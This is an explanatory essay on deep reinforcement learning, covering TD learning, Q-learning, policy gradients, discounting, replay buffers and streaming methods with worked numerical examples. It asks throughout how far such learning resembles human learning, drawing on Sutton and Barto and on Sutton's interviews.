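# Deep reinforcement learning as learning from a stream of experience, and how far it resembles human learning

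## What is reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for people to learn the same way?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. The system, or agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a new observation together with a number called the reward. This loop repeats thousands or millions of times, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon, chess and Go better than any person.

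People often describe reinforcement learning as the way humans and animals learn. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call it the form of machine learning closest to what humans and other animals do. Others use the comparison to predict that a machine that learns as a child does may come to know what a child knows, or to want what a child wants.

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, each training example is labeled with the correct output. A reinforcement learning agent gets feedback only on how well its own choice turned out, not on whether another choice would have been better. So it has to try different actions, including ones that currently look worse, while also trying to collect reward.

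### Reward, return and value

Sutton and Barto use the everyday example of a man named Phil making breakfast. He walks to the cupboard, opens it, picks out a cereal box, fetches a bowl, a spoon and the milk, and watches the milk as he pours so that it does not overflow. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only reward comes from eating. Phil's policy is the rule that takes him from his present situation to an action, or to the probabilities of several actions. For example, if the cupboard is shut, he opens it, and if the bowl is nearly full, he tips the carton back. None of the early steps brings a reward itself, but they lead to one later, so Phil has to aim at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards.

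Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once more for each further step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here G is the return and R₁ is the next reward. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts and Phil has no reason to get up. Without discounting, an endless run of rewards can have an infinite total, and policies with infinite totals can't be ranked by comparing those totals.

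The value function is the agent's estimate of the return from a situation if it keeps behaving as it does now. Sitting down with a full bowl of cereal and a spoon has a high value even though no reward has come yet. Finding the cereal box empty immediately lowers the estimate. Learning algorithms use these changes in the estimate to adjust the policy.

In a small problem, the agent can keep its values in a table with one entry per situation. Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses player that starts every undecided position at 0.5, a guess of even odds, and corrects the entries as it plays. Correcting one entry doesn't change the others. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of them. A neural network replaces the table with a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are used for every situation. There are far fewer weights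 than situations, so correcting the estimate for one situation changes the estimates for many others. This is how the backgammon program that Gerry Tesauro built in the early 1990s could choose good moves in positions it had never encountered. It is also a persistent problem, because correcting one estimate can make another worse. If Phil learned this way, a lesson about milk cartons might make him better at handling orange juice or worse at pouring tea.

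### Games that start over and lives that do not

Much of the best-known work uses episodic tasks, in which experience comes in separate runs and the environment returns to a starting position after each one. A game of Go, for example, lasts about 200 moves, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2022). The next game starts from an empty board, and the agent keeps only what it learned. A continuing task, such as running an industrial process or controlling a robot that stays in service for years, is not divided into runs.

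Sometimes the designer can choose whether to make a task episodic or continuing. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that must move back and forth to balance a hinged pole. In the episodic version, the agent receives 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and a fall ends the run. In the continuing version, it receives −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, with discounting, so a later fall counts less. Both versions favour keeping the pole up. But even in the continuing version, something stands the pole upright again after every fall.

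A person's life is continuing in a stricter sense, because no one can return to an earlier moment and try again. If Phil spills his milk, he can't undo the spill. He meets many situations only once, his earlier choices partly determine their order, and some mistakes rule out much of what he could have done later. His life will end, but he can't learn from the ending and start over. A Go program, by contrast, can lose a hundred thousand games from the same opening position and compare the results.

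### From puzzle boxes to algorithms

The idea is older than computers. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food visible outside. To open one of the boxes, a cat had to press a platform, pull a string and push a bar. The cats scratched and bit at everything until something worked, and over repeated trials their escape times fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. According to Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly tied to the situation and more likely to recur in it, while responses followed by discomfort become less likely. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a similar "pleasure-pain system" for a machine.

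Rewarded repetition does not fully explain learning. A rabbit learns to close its inner eyelid at a tone if a puff of air to the eye follows. If a light is then added to the tone, with the same puff following, the rabbit learns almost nothing about the light, even though the light and puff always occur together. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this effect, known as blocking, by proposing that animals learn only from surprise. In their model, the change on each trial is proportional to the difference between what happened and what all the signals present had jointly predicted. The tone already predicted the puff, so there was no difference from which to learn about the light.

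Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who began working together at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, extended this to predictions that change from moment to moment within a trial, and called the method temporal-difference learning. Their model predicted that if the light comes on before the tone, blocking should fail and the tone should even lose some of its strength. Nobody had observed this when the model was introduced, but Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham found it in rabbits in 1987. Sutton and Barto still describe the model as far from perfect, since it needs extra assumptions to reproduce many details of conditioning.

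Sutton and Barto based their algorithms partly on theories of animal learning, so it is not surprising that the algorithms resemble those theories. The 1987 rabbit study is better evidence because the model existed before the animals were tested. Much of the field's mathematics comes from optimal control, the study of how to steer a system over time, rather than from research on animals. Richard Bellman and others developed optimal control in the 1950s, largely without any learning, and Chris Watkins fully joined it to the trial-and-error tradition only in 1989. Sutton and Barto later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their part in this work, according to *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025) from Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton works.

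### The strong form of the comparison

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), Sutton now makes a much stronger claim than "closest". He describes a lifelong stream of sensation, action and reward, and says intelligence consists in changing the actions so that the stream contains more reward. Knowledge, for him, is knowledge of what will follow what in the stream, so an agent can test it by waiting to see what happens. "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there," he said of human intelligence, and he called language a small veneer on the surface. On this view, a person who plays chess or a video game is encountering different states of the one world they live in, rather than switching between tasks.

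Sutton applies the same account to long-term human goals. Someone who founds a company may wait ten years for the payoff. Each sign of progress raises the founder's estimated chance of success, and that increase rewards the step that produced it, just as capturing a piece rewards chess players long before they win the game.

The agent Sutton described to Patel has a policy, a value function, a perceptual part that works out where the agent is, and a model of what its actions lead to. The model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is a small though crucial part of that. Sutton is therefore not claiming that reward teaches everything, and a child who learns where the biscuits are without being rewarded for it does not refute him.

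In a later Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton appeared with Javed, a former student with whom he founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents of this kind. He rejected even the phrase "continual learning" because, he said, all learning is continual. This view rests on what the two call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains all the other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it must keep fitting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton would still let an agent start with prior knowledge, which he said "should be friends" with learning.

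Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the view into a forecast. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The two predict that systems which learn mostly from human-made data will give way to agents which learn mostly from their own interactions, and that these agents will surpass people in many fields. They give four features of such agents:

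- They live in long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. A health assistant, for instance, would follow a user's sleep and diet for months and carry what it learned forward.
- They act and observe through the environment itself, by running code or operating a telescope, and do not merely trade text with a person.
- Their rewards are measured consequences, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Today a human rater often judges an action before anyone has seen what it leads to. (Whether measured rewards would be safe is a separate dispute.)
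- They plan and reason about what their actions will lead to, and not necessarily in human terms.

Silver and Sutton compare agents to living things on some of these points more than others. They make the comparison explicitly for the long stream of experience and for action and observation, since an animal has no private text channel and even speech has to pass through muscles and senses. Their examples of rewards include hunger and pain alongside profit and energy consumption. They drop the comparison for reasoning, arguing that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought and that agents may find better ones. They forecast an agent in something like a person's position that ends up thinking in quite unhuman ways.

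Their leading example, AlphaProof, also learns from experience that is less continuous than a person's. This Google DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. That is a lot of experience, but it comes in separate attempts that each start afresh, like games of Go.

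### Evolution, lifetime and culture

"Human learning" can mean at least three processes, and people often switch between them when arguing about machines. One is evolution. A gazelle calf struggles to its feet minutes after birth and runs at 20 miles per hour half an hour later, mostly because its ability to run evolved through the survival and reproduction of earlier gazelles. Evolution of this sort uses very little of what happens in any one life. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with noughts and crosses. An evolutionary search holds a policy fixed for many games and scores it only by how often it wins, so a winning policy gets credit even for moves that never came up in play. A learner with a value function, by contrast, learns something from every position in a game.

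Evolution also produced the brain's ability to learn, and it determined which events, such as food or pain, work as rewards. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas treats temporal-difference learning as something organisms developed as their brains grew more complicated.

Within-lifetime learning is what one person or animal learns after conception, such as when Phil finds out that the milk has moved to another shelf. Thorndike's law describes this kind of learning, which is also the kind Sutton means.

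Patel raised cultural transmission with Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic can work out alone how to make the bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone. People developed the method over generations, and each new hunter copies it from elders, perhaps improving it slightly. Sutton accepted this account but called it "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction. He also makes the larger claim that imitation is not a basic form of animal learning. He pointed out that machines could inherit knowledge more easily than people do, because engineers can copy a trained network and let the copy keep learning, whereas every child has to start again.

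An agent that starts from random weights has inherited nothing from evolution and learned nothing from other people, unless its designers build in some of what they know. One training run then has to supply what a person gets from evolution, from other people and from their own experience. The choice of which process to compare it with can settle the conclusion in advance, because a million games of practice looks very slow compared with a childhood but very fast compared with evolution.

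### Where the analogy can hold or fail

Sutton and Barto warn that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and a family of methods for solving it, and that failing to distinguish the two causes many confusions. Comparing reinforcement learning with human learning requires this distinction and a couple more, which together give four levels at which the comparison can hold or fail.

One possible similarity is the problem that people and reinforcement learning agents face. Both act in a world they only partly know, where consequences arrive late. It is less certain that human goals can be described by a reward. Sutton and Barto adopt the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number over time. If human concerns do not reduce to one number, the analogy fails whatever algorithm the agent uses. If they do, that is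 still little evidence that people learn as the agent does, since an evolutionary search can tackle the same problem with agents that never learn during their lives.

A separate question is whether the brain changes its connections by the same update rule. A match would be striking, but it would show less than people tend to assume, because systems that share a rule can still behave very differently. Rescorla and Wagner's rule, which describes how a rabbit learns to blink at a signal, is essentially one that the engineers Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for fitting curves to data.

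The conditions of learning include what the learner brings to the task, how much experience it gets, and in what order. Thorndike's cats clawed and bit by instinct, as confined cats do, rather than choosing at random from every movement a cat can make. Clawing is most of what it takes to open a box by pulling a string. A robot that used the same learning rule but started by sending random commands to its motors could fail to get out of the same box in a week.

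The last thing to compare is what is learned, which includes the learner's skills, knowledge and aims, and how they carry over to new situations. Limited experience nearly always fits more than one solution, so two learners can match in everything else and still learn different things. Sutton himself told Patel that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, will find a solution to the problems encountered in training, but that nothing in it favours a solution that generalises well. Forecasts of what trained agents will be able to do, or what they will pursue, are about what is learned, whereas the cats and the rabbits are evidence about the problem and the rule.

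## How does an agent turn a stream of reward into better behaviour?

Phil's reward comes when he eats, several minutes after he opened the cupboard. If he learned only by strengthening whatever he did just before a reward, he would learn to lift his spoon but not to open the cupboard. An agent therefore needs a way to credit the earlier actions that led to a reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do this by predicting the return and correcting the prediction as events unfold.

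### Correcting one estimate with the next

The discounted return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, has a convenient property. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from one step later. A good value function V should therefore have the same property, at least on average: the value of the present situation S should equal the next reward R plus γ times the value of the next situation S′. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far the estimates are from this:

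δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, by adding αδ to V(S). The step size α, usually between 0 and 1, sets how far. A positive δ means that things are going better than the agent predicted, which can happen without any reward if the new situation has a high value. (Neuroscientists have compared δ with the activity of dopamine neurons.)

Consider an agent that passes through three situations, A, B and C, in that order. Leaving C gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The other steps give no reward. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. On the first pass, the steps from A to B and from B to C produce no error, because the rewards and the values are all 0. The last step gives δ = 1, so V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second pass, V(C) is already 0.5 when the agent moves from B to C, so the error for that step is 0.9 ×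 0.5 = 0.45 and V(B) rises to 0.225. V(A) stays at 0 until the third pass, when it rises to about 0.10.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After three passes | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct values | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With each pass, the reward affects the estimate for a situation one step further back. In a chain of a hundred situations, the agent would need a hundred passes to change its estimate for the first one.

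Monte Carlo methods instead wait until the run ends, then correct every estimate towards the return that actually followed. Sutton and Barto compare the two approaches using a drive home from work. As the driver leaves the highway, he expects to need another 15 minutes, but he gets stuck behind a truck and needs 23. A Monte Carlo learner waits until he is home and finds that the estimate was 8 minutes too low. A TD learner finds 5 minutes of that error as soon as the driver is behind the truck and revises his forecast. It assigns the other 3 to the revised forecast, which was also too low. The TD errors add up to the Monte Carlo error, but they are available earlier, and each one corrects the estimate that was wrong at that point. Monte Carlo methods also need the run to end, and a continuing task may never end.

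Monte Carlo and TD learning can also give different values from the same data. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples has eight runs. One starts in A, moves to B and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The value of B is 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1. A Monte Carlo learner gives A a value of 0, because the only run from A ended with no reward. A TD learner that goes over the eight runs repeatedly settles on 3/4 for A, because A led to B. The Monte Carlo answer fits the data perfectly, but the TD answer should predict future runs better, provided that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If it does (for example, because milk from A has gone sour and the agent can't see that), TD learning wrongly treats different situations as the same. TD methods have usually learned faster on tasks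 with some randomness, though as of 2018 nobody had proved that they must.

### Passing credit back faster

An eligibility trace speeds up learning in the three-state chain without making the agent wait until it reaches the end. The trace is a number the agent keeps for each situation. It goes up by 1 when the agent visits that situation and is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error then changes the estimate for every situation in proportion to that situation's trace.

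With λ = 0.9, each trace is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at every step. When the agent collects its first reward, the trace is 1 for C, 0.81 for B and about 0.656 for A. The error is still 1 and the step size still 0.5, so a single pass gives C a value of 0.5, B 0.405 and A 0.328. Without the trace, A had reached only 0.10 after three passes.

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives a method close to Monte Carlo that also works in tasks that never end. On a random walk through 19 situations, Sutton and Barto got the smallest errors with λ between 0 and 1. However, a trace assigns credit by recency, which is a poor guide to cause. If Phil hums while he pours the milk, the humming gets as much credit as the pouring, and he can learn which one mattered only from mornings when he does one without the other.

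When a neural network estimates the values, the trace has one number for each weight instead of one for each situation. It accumulates the gradients, which measure how much each weight affected recent estimates, so the agent doesn't need to store what it saw. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) builds several algorithms around this product of TD error and trace, all of which learn from each interaction as it arrives. Early attempts to do this with deep networks were unstable.

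### Learning which action to take

A value function tells the agent how well things are going. It tells the agent what to do only if the agent also knows where each action leads. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, avoids this requirement by estimating the value of each action in each situation, written Q(S, A). After each step, the agent adds α times the following error to Q(S, A):

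δ = R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

The "max" picks out the highest-valued action in the next situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes tries a random one in case that turns out better.

Because of the max, Q-learning estimates what would happen if the agent took the action it rates highest at every later step, whatever it does next. The agent can therefore learn from actions that an older policy or another agent chose. But it can collect less reward when the policy it evaluates differs from the one it follows. Sutton and Barto put an agent on a grid where the shortest route to the goal ran along the edge of a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, a fall gave −100 and sent the agent back to the start, and the agent picked its move at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the route along the edge, which is best for an agent that never moves at random,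 but this agent's random moves kept taking it over the cliff. Another algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the max with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. It learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

The two agents faced the same problem with the same reward, and their update rules differed in one term, yet one learned to walk along the cliff edge and the other learned to stay back from it. So even if people learn from TD errors, that alone would not show which of the two paths they would learn to take.

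The max also tends to make Q-learning overestimate values, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. In a small test by Sutton and Barto, the agent could stop with a reward of zero or enter a situation with many actions, each of which lost 0.1 on average. At first, the Q-learning agent chose to enter much more often than to stop, because the results were noisy and at least one of the many actions looked profitable.

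### Changing the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without estimating what each action is worth. With two actions, for example, the agent has a numerical preference for each. The softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their total. If the preferences are equal, each action has a probability of 50%.

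The agent picks one action and compares the outcome with what it expected. The difference is the advantage. In the simplest version of the rule, the preference for the chosen action rises by

α × advantage × (1 − probability of the chosen action)

and the preference for the other action falls by α × advantage × that action's own probability. With α = 0.5 and an advantage of 1, the chosen action gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.25. The gap between the preferences is now 0.5, and the chosen action's probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. A second equally good surprise would raise it to about 71%. An advantage of −1 on the first try would have cut it to 38%.

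Comparing rewards with expectations can make learning much faster. Sutton and Barto gave an agent ten options whose average rewards were all near 4. An agent that used the raw reward strengthened nearly everything it tried, because every option gave some reward, and it found the best option much more slowly than an agent that first subtracted its average reward so far. Subtracting such a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

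REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, multiplies each update by the full return, so it can update only after the run ends. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo also waited for final outcomes. Waiting is practical in Go, but much less so for someone founding a company.

Actor-critic methods remove the wait by using the TD error as the advantage. The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a value function, and both learn from the same δ. Suppose that at B in the three-state chain the agent can either move to C or quit with no reward, each with a probability of 50%. It has been through the chain once, so V(C) is 0.5 and V(B) is still 0. If it now moves to C, δ is 0.45, although no reward has arrived. The critic raises V(B), and the actor, with a step size of 0.5, raises the probability of moving to C to about 56%. This is the mechanism behind Sutton's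 claim that signs of progress reward the founder along the way. However, if the critic is wrong, the actor learns its mistakes. Sutton and Barto think this bias is often worth accepting, because updates based on whole returns vary so much from run to run that learning is slow.

All of these methods use reward as a number in a formula that changes the weights. Whether an agent trained this way comes to pursue reward is a separate question.

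### Discounting and the ten-year payoff

A common choice for γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 100 after discounting, the same as 100 steps without discounting, so people speak of a horizon of about 100 steps. For a robot that acts ten times a second, that is ten seconds. The cut-off is gradual. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

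The founder in Patel's example gets a billion-dollar payoff after ten years. If the founder made only one decision a day, the payoff would be about 3,650 steps away, and with γ = 0.99 its present value would be about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Temporal-difference learning doesn't solve this problem, because the values it passes back are also discounted. For the payoff to count at half its size, γ would have to be about 0.9998, and higher still if the founder made more than one decision a day.

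Raising γ close to 1 slows convergence and can make learning unstable, according to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). The discounted solution also depends on where the agent starts, which should hardly matter in a task that goes on forever. The task itself usually doesn't determine what γ should be. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes it as a "typically unphysical" setting that researchers must tune.

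The alternative for continuing tasks is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run. The agent keeps a running estimate of that average, written R̄, and asks whether each stretch of experience goes better or worse than usual. The TD error becomes

δ = R − R̄ + V(S′) − V(S)

with no γ in it. Suppose that the end of the three-state chain leads back to A, so that the agent goes round forever and collects 1 on each lap. The average reward is 1/3. The values now measure how much better or worse than average the agent's prospects are, and they come to −1/3 for A, 0 for B and 1/3 for C. Once these values are right, δ is zero at every step, including the one that brings the reward, because the agent has already taken the reward into account.

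Sutton and Barto prove that a policy's average discounted return in a continuing task equals its average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), if each situation counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there. On this ring with γ = 0.9, the discounted values are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69, and their average is 3.33, which is 10 times the average reward of 1/3. The factor is 1/(1 − γ) because each reward appears in full in the return of the step just before it, multiplied by γ in the return of the step before that, and so on. Ranking policies by their average discounted return therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever γ is, even 0.

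Discounting does make a difference if the agent tries to maximise the return from each situation separately. With a table of values this is a well-defined goal, because some policy is at least as good as every other from every situation. A network with fewer weights than situations may be unable to represent that policy, so it may have to do worse in one situation to do better in another. The discounted returns from each situation don't determine which trade-off to make. For this reason *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues for dropping discounting in continuing tasks and adopting an objective such as average reward. It adds that many tasks with very long episodes are "episodic in name only" and face the same difficulty.

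Researchers have been slower to use average reward with deep networks. The algorithms in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) worked only with tables of values. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* adapts a well-known deep actor-critic algorithm to maximise average reward.

Average reward has its own problems as a description of a human life. The standard theory assumes that the starting point and any early decision have only temporary effects, so that in the long run only the policy matters. That assumption suits a server that accepts or rejects customers all day, which is one of Sutton and Barto's examples, but not Phil, who can do lasting damage by burning down his kitchen. An average over an endless future also gives no weight to any finite stretch of time, and Phil's whole life is finite. Discounting gives almost no weight to his old age when he is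 young, and the long-run average ignores everything he does before it settles down, so neither obviously matches what people care about.

### What happens in situations the agent has never met

A network with only two weights can show how correcting one estimate changes others. Suppose Phil describes each situation with two features. The first is 1 whenever he is about to pour a drink, and the second is 1 if the drink is hot. Pouring milk is (1, 0) and pouring tea is (1, 1). The network estimates a situation's value by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Both weights start at 0, and an update adds αδ times each feature to that feature's weight.

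Phil pours milk for the first time and it goes well, with a return of 1. With α = 0.5, the first weight rises to 0.5, and so does the value of pouring milk. The value of pouring tea also rises to 0.5, although Phil has never poured tea. After many more mornings with milk, both values are close to 1. If each drink had its own feature, as in a table, the value of tea would still be 0.

Suppose that tea in fact has a return of −1 because Phil scalds himself. When he first pours some, δ is −2, and both weights fall by 1. The value of tea is now −1, which is correct, but the value of milk has dropped from 1 to 0, erasing what he had learned about milk. Weights of 1 and −2 would get both drinks right, and Phil's weights would approach those values if he kept pouring both.

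If he never pours tea, however, nothing corrects its value. The second feature is 0 in every situation he meets, so the second weight never changes. If that weight had started at 5 instead of 0, Phil would go on valuing tea at 6 while valuing milk correctly. The usual measure of error in a value function would still be zero, because it multiplies the squared error in each situation by the share of time the agent spends there, which is zero for tea.

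The same weighting affects situations the agent rarely meets. Sutton and Barto trained a learner on a random walk through 1,000 positions, with one shared value for each block of 100. In the first block, the learner visited position 100 more than three times as often as position 1, so the shared value ended up closer to the correct value for position 100 than to the one for position 1. In most tasks the agent's own policy also affects where it spends its time, so an agent that learns to avoid a cliff stops collecting evidence about it.

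In a deep network, training adjusts the features as well as their weights, so nobody has to specify in advance that tea counts as a kind of milk. In his interview with Patel, Sutton defines generalisation as the influence of training in one state on what the agent does in others, which can be good or bad. He credits good generalisation to researchers, who try different representations until one works. The example of Phil's tea partly supports Sutton, since Phil's experience with milk fitted a tea value of 1 just as well as a value of 6. But the learning procedure also affected how Phil generalised. It started the weights at zero and left the unused one there, so it treated hot drinks like cold ones, which is a bad guess if hot drinks scald Phil.

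As training objectives, average reward and discounted return also score behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Its behaviour in other situations depends on the network, the initial weights and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Two agents can therefore earn the same reward in training and behave differently in situations they didn't meet there.

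## Why do most deep agents store their experience?

The methods described so far can learn from each step as it happens and then discard it. Most deep reinforcement learning systems instead save each transition (the situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation) in a replay buffer, which often holds the last million, and train the network on random samples from it. Nobody has found an animal that keeps such a record. If deep networks need one, they learn under different conditions from animals, even if both use the same update rule.

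### Why learning one step at a time goes wrong

Consecutive experiences resemble each other. In a video game, one frame is nearly identical to the next, and an agent may spend ten minutes in a cave before it sees daylight. Each update in the cave changes weights that the network also uses outdoors, so it can erase what the network learned there, just as Phil's first cup of tea wiped out what he had learned about milk. Alternating between the drinks would have fixed Phil's problem, but real experience rarely alternates. The agent's own choices can make its experience even less varied. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's moves keep it in one area of a game, so it trains mostly on that area and gets stuck there.

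The size of the updates is also erratic. A step size of 0.5 corrected half of Phil's error about milk but all of his error about tea, because tea has two active features and milk has one. If each of tea's features had a value of 2 instead of 1, the same step size would have changed his estimate by four times the error. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the features, and it can vary greatly from one step to the next. Averaging over a batch of transitions limits the effect of an extreme gradient, which has its full effect when an agent learns from one transition at a time.

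Another problem with temporal-difference learning is that its targets move. The target for one situation includes the network's own estimate for the next, so, as *Bootstrapping a DQN Replay Memory with Synthetic Experiences* (2020) points out, an update changes both the estimate and the target. Sutton and Barto illustrate the danger with a network with a single weight, w. It values one situation at w and the next at 2w. No step brings a reward, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose that w is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. On the step from the first situation to the second, the TD error is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and w rises to 10.8. This also raises the target, so the next error is 8.64. If the agent keeps training only on this step, w grows by 8% each time, without limit.

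Sutton and Barto call the cause the "deadly triad", because the growth requires a combination of three things:

- **Bootstrapping**, which means learning from another estimate. A Monte Carlo learner would use the actual return of 0, and w would shrink.
- **Function approximation**, which here means that the two situations share a weight, as they would not in a table.
- **Off-policy data**, which means training on a different mix of situations from the one the current policy produces. An agent that follows its own policy has to leave the second situation as often as it enters it. If the run then ends without reward, the update on leaving cuts w by 40%, which more than cancels the 8% rise.

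### Buffers, frozen targets and batches

According to lecture slides from the University of Alberta, Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in 1992, and the rehearsal of old examples in neural networks dates back to 1987. Experience replay became standard after 2015, when DeepMind researchers published DQN, a form of Q-learning that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. DQN stores recent transitions, draws a random batch of them for each update and averages the results. It also computes its targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which it refreshes only occasionally.

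The one-weight example shows how far these measures help. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 0.9 × 20 = 18, and w climbs towards 18 and stops. When the agent refreshes the copy, the target jumps to about 32, and w starts climbing again. The target network therefore slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The buffer helps more here, because random samples from it include the step out of the second situation as well as the step into it. But the buffer also contains transitions from older policies, so it introduces off-policy learning, one part of the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning from such data with a neural network is not guaranteed to be harmless.

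The combination worked in practice. The DQN researchers reported that without replay their agent "could get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically". Most of the field adopted their design. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), widely used versions of nearly every popular algorithm that learns from old data still store a million transitions and sample them uniformly.

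Panahi and colleagues also found that an agent could do without most of that record as long as the remaining pieces were connected. When they kept only every tenth transition from a small data set, the value estimates diverged. Each stored transition led to a situation that the agent no longer trained on, so nothing corrected the values it was learning from. When they instead stored the same number of ten-step jumps, each starting where the last one ended, the estimates were correct. An agent that combined this chain of jumps with a small buffer of recent transitions performed as well as one with the usual large buffer in a pinball game and across 12 Atari games, with 10 to 50 times less storage.

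### The stream barrier

Elsayed and colleagues studied what happens when deep networks store no past experience. They call the failure to learn this way the stream barrier. In the revised version of their study, they measured it on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. They cut the buffer to a single transition for DQN and for two standard control algorithms, PPO and SAC. They also trained deep networks with Q-learning and an actor-critic method, both designed for streaming. For every task, they tried 30 settings of each algorithm and kept the best.

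The table gives the median score across tasks, where 0 is no better than random play and 1 is the best result any compared method got on that task. Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC are two of the streaming algorithms Elsayed and colleagues propose as a solution.

| Algorithm | Transitions stored | Tasks | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream-SARSA | none | Atari | 0.975 |
| DQN | 1,000,000 | Atari | 0.662 |
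| Q-learning | none | Atari | 0.148 |
| DQN | 1 | Atari | below 0.001 |
| Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1,000,000 or 2,048 | Control | 1.0 |
| Stream-RAC | none | Control | 0.519 |
| PPO | 1 | Control | 0.072 |
| SAC | 1 | Control | 0.044 |
| Actor-critic | none | Control | 0.003 |

The plain actor-critic method diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks. The standard algorithms scored low with small and medium-sized buffers, and their scores generally improved with large ones, though not steadily.

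### How Stream-X learns without a buffer

Elsayed and colleagues' Stream-X method starts from an ordinary streaming algorithm with eligibility traces and tries to make every update safe. It first puts the agent's inputs on a common scale, using a running mean and variance for each. It also divides each reward by a running measure of how much the discounted sum of past rewards varies. It uses past rewards because the scale of the returns, which would be a more natural choice, depends on rewards that haven't arrived yet.

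Two other techniques change the network itself. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer so that their average and spread stay the same from one input to the next. Sparse initialisation sets 95% of the weights to zero at the start. Dissimilar situations then share fewer active connections, so an early lesson about tea interferes less with learning about milk.

The last ingredient is a new optimiser, which limits how far each weight can move. Let u be the change that the learning rule proposes for a weight, which is usually the TD error times the trace. The optimiser keeps a slowly fading record, v, of the largest recent proposal and divides by it:

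v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu / (v + ε)

Here β is 0.99995 and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because v is never smaller than the current proposal, no weight can move by more than α in one step. If v is 1 and α is 0.0003, a proposal of 0.5 moves the weight by 0.00015, and an unusual proposal of 100 moves it by just under 0.0003. RMSProp, a common optimiser that divides by a running average, could move the weight by up to about 32 times its step size in such a case. However, the unusual proposal slows later learning. It raises v to 100, so a normal proposal of 0.5 then moves the weight by only 0.0000015, and v takes about 92,000 steps to fall back to 1.

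Elsayed and colleagues developed the recipe on five control tasks and a set of simplified Atari games. They then used one group of settings per algorithm everywhere else, while giving the streaming algorithms they compared it with the best of 30 settings for each task. The Atari result is especially convincing because they had not adjusted anything on the full games. On the control tasks, storing experience still has a clear advantage, as the table shows.

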